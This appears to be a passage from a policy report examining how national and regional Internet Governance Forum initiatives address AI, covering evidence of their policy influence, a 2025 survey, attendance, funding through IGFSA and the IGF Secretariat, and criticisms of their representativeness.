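The last row covers the risks that people lose control of highly capable AI systems, that such systems help someone build a biological weapon, or that AI research speeds up faster than governments can respond. It also covers the resulting policy questions, such as who should test a powerful model before its release. Speakers may have touched on these in sessions with broad titles like "AI governance", but organisers did not make them separate topics. The Mano River call includes cybersecurity, but as a topic alongside AI rather than a problem AI makes worse.

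This emphasis is reasonable because few countries have a company that builds the most advanced models, and a national forum has more to contribute on how its own schools and ministries use AI. But the dangers of advanced models would cross borders, and every government at the Global Dialogue may have to take a position on them. If the UN relied on the forums for local views, it would probably learn a lot about everyday harms and very little about what people think of the larger risks.

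A new training programme could help a little. The Secretariat and GIZ, the German development agency, designed a pilot to teach youth forum organisers strategic foresight, a set of methods for thinking through possible futures, and to apply it to AI governance. More than 80 people applied for about 40 places. In the course outline (IGF, 2026), participants identify what will drive AI governance in their own context and work through existing scenarios. The course has three one-hour online sessions in October and a hybrid session in December, which is enough to introduce the methods but not to make participants experts on advanced AI.

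### What is planned for Nairobi

As of 6 December 2026, the global IGF was due to meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December. Kenya, the host, had proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". APC reports that the final theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The change keeps AI prominent but makes the internet the thing to be governed.

The pilot of the Internet Governance Policy Labs is limited in a similar way. The IGF Secretariat announced it to the NRIs in June and encouraged them to contribute. It appears to be the same pilot as the "Internet Governance Lab" in CADE's *IGF opens call for Internet Governance Lab proposals* (2026). That lab is about how AI affects the internet's architecture, operation, use, openness and governance. Anyone could submit a practical proposal of up to 1,000 words by 15 September. The organisers planned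 to select no more than three, and participants in Nairobi will test each one's assumptions and feasibility. They will not negotiate a text, and taking part does not mean endorsing a proposal.

This format has an advantage over an ordinary panel because it produces written proposals that later researchers can look for in official texts. But the call is open to everyone, so the Lab may not include any proposals from national or regional forums. An AI proposal about hospitals or schools would also fit poorly unless its author could relate it to the internet.

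Cassa proposed separate "NRI Labs" in which forums would compare practical experience, but these are further off. According to a July 2026 session document published by ITU, participants agreed to keep refining the model and to explore pilots in future IGF cycles. EuroDIG's *Messages from Brussels* (2026) also mentions cooperative labs on AI and child protection as something forums could try.

The forums' own five sessions could cover AI, but the coordinators had not chosen topics when they met in June. Some coordinators wanted to use the sessions to explain to outsiders what the forums are for. That is understandable, since many officials have never heard of the network, but it would leave less time for AI or any other policy question.

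At the same June meeting, the Secretariat raised the idea of an AI-supported tool for finding experience and good practice across the network, and coordinators welcomed it. The tool could make the forums' work on AI much easier to find, provided it links each claim to a transcript or report so that a remark like Basgupul's is not presented as a policy success.

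## What studies, surveys and funding figures show

Single cases such as Mauritius do not show whether the forums generally influence policy. Researchers who studied the wider network found that it has grown, trained many people and probably helped with practical projects such as internet exchange points. They found less evidence that it has affected laws, and very little about AI. Funding is easier to measure, and there is little of it. The main association that funds the forums plans to give them $50,000 in total in 2026.

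### Studies from before the AI debate

*Multistakeholderism in Praxis* (Epstein and Nonnecke, 2016) compared national and regional forums using documents, meeting transcripts and interviews with people who ran them. It covered each forum's structure, funding, agenda, format, participants and potential influence on policy debates. Organisers interpreted "multistakeholder" differently depending on local politics, culture and economics. This matters to anyone collecting views on AI through the network, since two forums with the same label may have consulted very different kinds of people. Epstein and Nonnecke aimed to map the forums and build a framework for thinking about them, not to test whether any forum changed a policy.

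APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2017* (2017) collects 54 reports on the forums: 40 on countries, seven on regions and seven on general themes. Academics, journalists and activists wrote them, and many had organised or taken part in the forums. The collection is not limited to success stories, since it also covers places without a national forum, such as Serbia and Seychelles.

In the preface, APC's director Chat Garcia Ramilo lists the problems that recurred across the regional reports: one or two groups had too much control, the regular participants were turning into a closed elite, routine was stifling new ideas, and money was short. National forums shared most of these problems and also struggled to make their conclusions relevant to policy. The criticisms are somewhat credible because they come from people who mostly want the forums to succeed. However, each writer chose what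 to emphasise, so the reports are poor evidence of how common each problem was.

David Souter complains in the same volume that supporters measured success mostly by the number of forums and participants. The number of forums can rise even when few countries hold one every year. In a mapping for APC, Roxana Bassi counted 23 national meetings in 2011 and 53 in 2017, but only seven countries appear in the list every year: Brazil, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The records were incomplete, so more countries may have met every year. Continuity matters for AI because a government can take years to write a law, and a forum that meets once can comment on only one stage of it.

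The largest study is *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), which the UK's technology ministry commissioned to inform the WSIS+20 review. The team interviewed 48 people and used AI tools to search for patterns in 1,548 documents totalling about 12 million words, including workshop transcripts and reports from the global IGF and the NRIs.

Their best case concerns internet exchange points, where local networks swap traffic directly instead of sending it through expensive foreign connections. Africa had 19 of them in 2010 and 53 in 2023. According to Caeiro and colleagues, the idea spread in stages:

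1. Experts at the global IGF explained why exchange points were useful and what stood in their way.
2. From 2012, participants in African regional forums discussed how to pay for more of them, and one organiser used the process to win a grant.
3. National forums brought competing network operators together with regulators to deal with licences, local rules and distrust between the companies.

This account is plausible because an exchange point needs rivals to cooperate, and a neutral meeting can help with that. But the government of Luxembourg and a European Union fund also paid for exchange points, and the team did not compare countries that had a forum with similar countries that did not, so we cannot tell how many exchange points would have been built without the forums. Supporters sometimes leave out this uncertainty. For example, InternetNZ's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance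 Forum* attributes the growth to "sharing ideas at IGF sessions" without mentioning other causes.

Uganda is a closer parallel to AI policy. A civil society interviewee recalled that while the government was developing its cyber laws in 2009 and 2010, the ministry presented its plans at the national forum and received comments. A ministry could do the same with an AI bill. However, the interviewee did not identify a provision that changed because of the comments, and the same evidence is missing from the more recent AI cases.

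The least encouraging finding in *Net Effects* is that the NRIs' effect on the global IGF's agenda is "unclear, or at best, non-linear". This is hard to dismiss because the study is otherwise so favourable to the IGF. It concludes that the NRIs' real value lies in local coordination and training. One interviewee recalled that five or six NRI coordinators joined the IGF's advisory group in 2018, but their membership is a weak substitute for a traceable path from a local session to a global text.

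In the same study, 70 per cent of interviewees gave the IGF at least 4 out of 5 for policy impact on their region or stakeholder group. All the interviewees had extensive experience of the IGF, and people who tried it once and gave up would probably have scored it lower. The question was also about the IGF in general, not the NRIs.

### The Secretariat's 2025 survey

The most recent attempt to collect evidence from the whole network is a survey the IGF Secretariat ran in late 2025. More than 80 forums answered, according to the Secretariat's *National, (Sub)Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives Virtual Meeting XI Summary Report* (2025). That is a little under half of the about 177 forums recognised at the time.

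The IGF Secretariat's *NRIs Survey* (2025), a set of preliminary slides, asked organisers to rate decision-makers' participation in their forum, say whether the forum had solid local funding and recognition, and list the topics regularly on its agenda. It also asked whether forums contribute to local decisions or only take part as a token.

The survey's main claim about AI is also in the slides, which list new policies on data protection, child protection and AI, "adopted following multistakeholder consultations", as examples of impact. The slides don't name the countries, policies or forums involved. "Following" means only that the consultations came first, and, as in Mauritius, the forums may not have held them. The claim would become useful if the Secretariat published the name of each policy and the session where people discussed it.

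One reason for caution is that organisers were assessing their own forums. They put a lot of unpaid work into them, and few people in that position would report that it made no difference. They also had a say in the questionnaire, because the Secretariat asked them to review its proposals for the survey, according to the IGF Secretariat's *National, (Sub)Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives Virtual Meeting IX Summary Report* (2025). The timing may also have affected their answers, because governments were about to decide the IGF's future. The IGF Secretariat's *National, (Sub)Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives Virtual Meeting X Summary Report* (2025) records that the Secretariat was considering sending the results to the diplomats who led the negotiations.

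The missing answers are an even bigger problem. Suppose 48 of 80 responding forums (60 per cent) had reported an effect on policy. The true share would be 27 per cent if none of the other 97 forums had any effect, and 82 per cent if all of them did. The real figure would probably lie well inside that range, but no one could tell where from the survey alone.

Almost 30 forums answered after the October meeting, and the IGF Secretariat found that their answers did not significantly change the percentages. If late respondents resemble prompt ones, the forums that never answered may not be very different either. I would not rely on this too heavily, because a forum that ignores a deadline extension and an individual reminder may have no active organiser. Participants also warned in October that language could be a barrier for some communities. The Secretariat agreed to share anonymised answers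 with the network and to list the forums that had responded. The list would at least show which regions are missing.

The Internet Society Foundation is another funder. Its report *Shaping the Future of the Internet* (2026) draws on 52 sponsorship applications that organisers submitted in 2024 and 2025, and credits the forums with giving officials knowledge that influences their policy work at home. This evidence has the same weakness as the previous funder's, but to a greater degree, because applicants have a strong reason to describe their influence generously.

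### Who attends

National forums attract more than 150 people on average and regional ones more than 300, according to the IGF's 2026 brochure. At that average, 100 national forums in a year would have more than 15,000 attendances, compared with just over 9,000 participants at the global IGF in 2025. Some people would appear in both figures, and some would attend several forums.

Caeiro and colleagues found that the location of the global IGF strongly affects how many people attend from the surrounding region. An African participant may find it easy to attend when the meeting is in Africa and very hard when it is in East Asia. National forums have a clear advantage because they always meet nearby. About 60 per cent of them are in countries of the G77, a coalition of developing countries, so there are forums in many of the places that global meetings tend to miss.

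A nearby forum is not necessarily representative, though. Souter reports a South Asian participant's warning that youth forums will not widen participation if everyone comes from elite schools and universities in the capital. The averages don't show how many people were attending for the first time or how many worked outside internet policy. The Secretariat could fill part of this gap with little effort by publishing totals from the attendance figures that forums already send it.

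### Money and volunteers

The IGF Support Association (IGFSA), a non-profit founded in Switzerland in 2014, funds forums mainly in developing countries. IGFSA's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives the total allocated since it began as $651,000 in one place and $601,000 in another. The report doesn't make clear whether the total includes the $345,000 that IGFSA has contributed to the UN's own IGF fund. Even the higher figure averages less than $60,000 a year.

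IGFSA plans to give the forums $50,000 in 2026. It supported 25 of them in 2025, or 26 by another count in the same report. If it supports 25 again, the average grant will be about $2,000. Spread evenly over 180 forums, the money would come to about $278 each. Markus Kummer reported in 2017 that national forums received $2,000 and regional ones $3,500, so grants have probably lost value to inflation since then.

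The UN gives larger grants to fewer forums, as the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) explains.

| Funder | Forums supported in 2025 | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|
| IGFSA | 25 or 26 | About $2,000 on average, if the 2026 budget goes to a similar number |
| IGF Secretariat | 11 named | Up to $5,000 for national, $6,000 for sub-regional and $12,000 for regional forums |

No forum appears on both lists for 2025. Together the two funders therefore reached about 36 forums, or roughly a fifth of those recognised.

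The IGF's new permanent status has not yet made it easier to fund national and regional forums. Jennifer Chung, IGFSA's secretary, told the board of the company behind the .asia domain that IGFSA's support for forums had fallen by 4 per cent in 2025 (Chung, 2026, *DotAsia Internet Governance SIA*). Chung described IGFSA's finances as "on hold" until the funding arrangements for a permanent IGF become clear. According to the Internet Governance Forum, forum coordinators who met in January 2026 also expected money to stay tight, and suggested a checklist of non-cash contributions that forums could ask for.

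The forums also have other sources of income. Domain registries such as those for .uk and .ca have strongly supported their national forums, and other forums have local sponsors or help from government. The figure of $278 therefore shows how little international money there is, and a forum may cost far more than that to run. A grant of $2,000 may matter little to a forum in a rich country, but Kummer found that such grants were very helpful to many others as a first contribution. Depending on one local sponsor is also risky, because a ministry or company that pays for the meeting may expect a say in the agenda.

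According to Digital Watch's summary, funding was a leading concern at the NRIs' coordination session in June 2025. Forums also depend on a few committed people. Caeiro and colleagues counted five regional and sub-regional forums that had become inactive, but had no count of inactive national forums. The reasons included a lack of money, leaders leaving without a clear successor, and other forums taking over the same subjects.

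National forums can pause for years, even in rich countries. IGF-USA, the American forum, paused for three years before September 2026, while companies based in the United States were releasing many of the most capable AI models. It remained part of the network, and the IGF Secretariat lists Judith Hellerstein as its representative at the coordinators' meeting in June 2026, but having a coordinator does little for people who want a public meeting about AI.

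Small budgets probably also explain some of the missing evidence. Volunteers can organise a day of discussion on AI with a borrowed room and unpaid speakers. It takes much more time to follow a bill for the next two years, compare drafts and interview officials, and few forums can pay someone to do it.

### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

**Businesses and governments often stay away.** Digital Watch's *NRI Main Session* lists engaging all stakeholders, especially governments, among the forums' main difficulties. Souter found that the companies that do come could be mostly multinationals or national telecoms operators, with few local firms. This matters for AI because a bank or clinic that uses an AI system has different interests from the company that sells it.

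European organisers said companies respond better when a session deals with a concrete problem, offers visible value or gives them access to decision-makers, according to Digital Watch's *Implementing WSIS20 review outcomes through collaboration amongst European national and regional initiatives* (2026). A session on how to buy a medical AI system would probably meet the first two conditions better than a general panel on AI ethics.

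On governments, the IGF brochure cites the South Eastern European forum. The president of Slovenia's National Assembly was patron of its 2018 meeting, and committees from both chambers of Romania's parliament were partners in 2019. The brochure calls the results "real impact", but it describes only attendance and greater awareness among legislators. These are useful, since a forum can hardly influence MPs who never come, but they fall short of a change in the law.

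**One group or the state can take over a forum.** Ramilo's preface raises this risk for forums in general, and it is probably greatest in countries where a forum depends on heavy government involvement. Kummer answers that any consultation is a significant step forward where officials used to decide alone. A Latin American interviewee in *Net Effects* similarly valued the forums for bringing officials "down to earth".

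I find this reply persuasive for some AI questions and weak for others. A forum led by a ministry could still collect useful comments on AI in schools, but it would be a poor place to criticise the government's own use of facial recognition.

Organisers have also considered clearer rules on committees' mandates, how long members serve and how committees make decisions. Such rules would make it easier to spot a committee that the same few people had controlled for years, provided that forums published the information. According to the IGF Secretariat, organisers concluded in June 2026 that practices differed so much that they might need more consultation before recommending anything.

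Nobody has measured the effect of these forums, and organisers largely accept this criticism. The NRIs (2025) proposed in their WSIS+20 position that they consider a mechanism for following up IGF messages, and coordinators have since discussed adding guidance on measuring impact to the Toolkit. IGFSA's *89th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) records the idea that forums could assess themselves with a simplified version of UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators and check the findings at their meetings. These indicators are designed to describe the state of the internet in a country, so they would reveal little about what a forum had changed.

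Some supporters would add that the forums shouldn't be judged by their influence on policy, since people learn from them and make contacts they would not otherwise have. Those benefits are a good reason to keep funding the forums, but a weaker reason for the UN to rely on them for local views on AI.

For a better test, several forums could each publish one or two specific recommendations before their governments draft an AI law. Researchers could then compare the resulting laws with those of similar countries where no forum made a recommendation.
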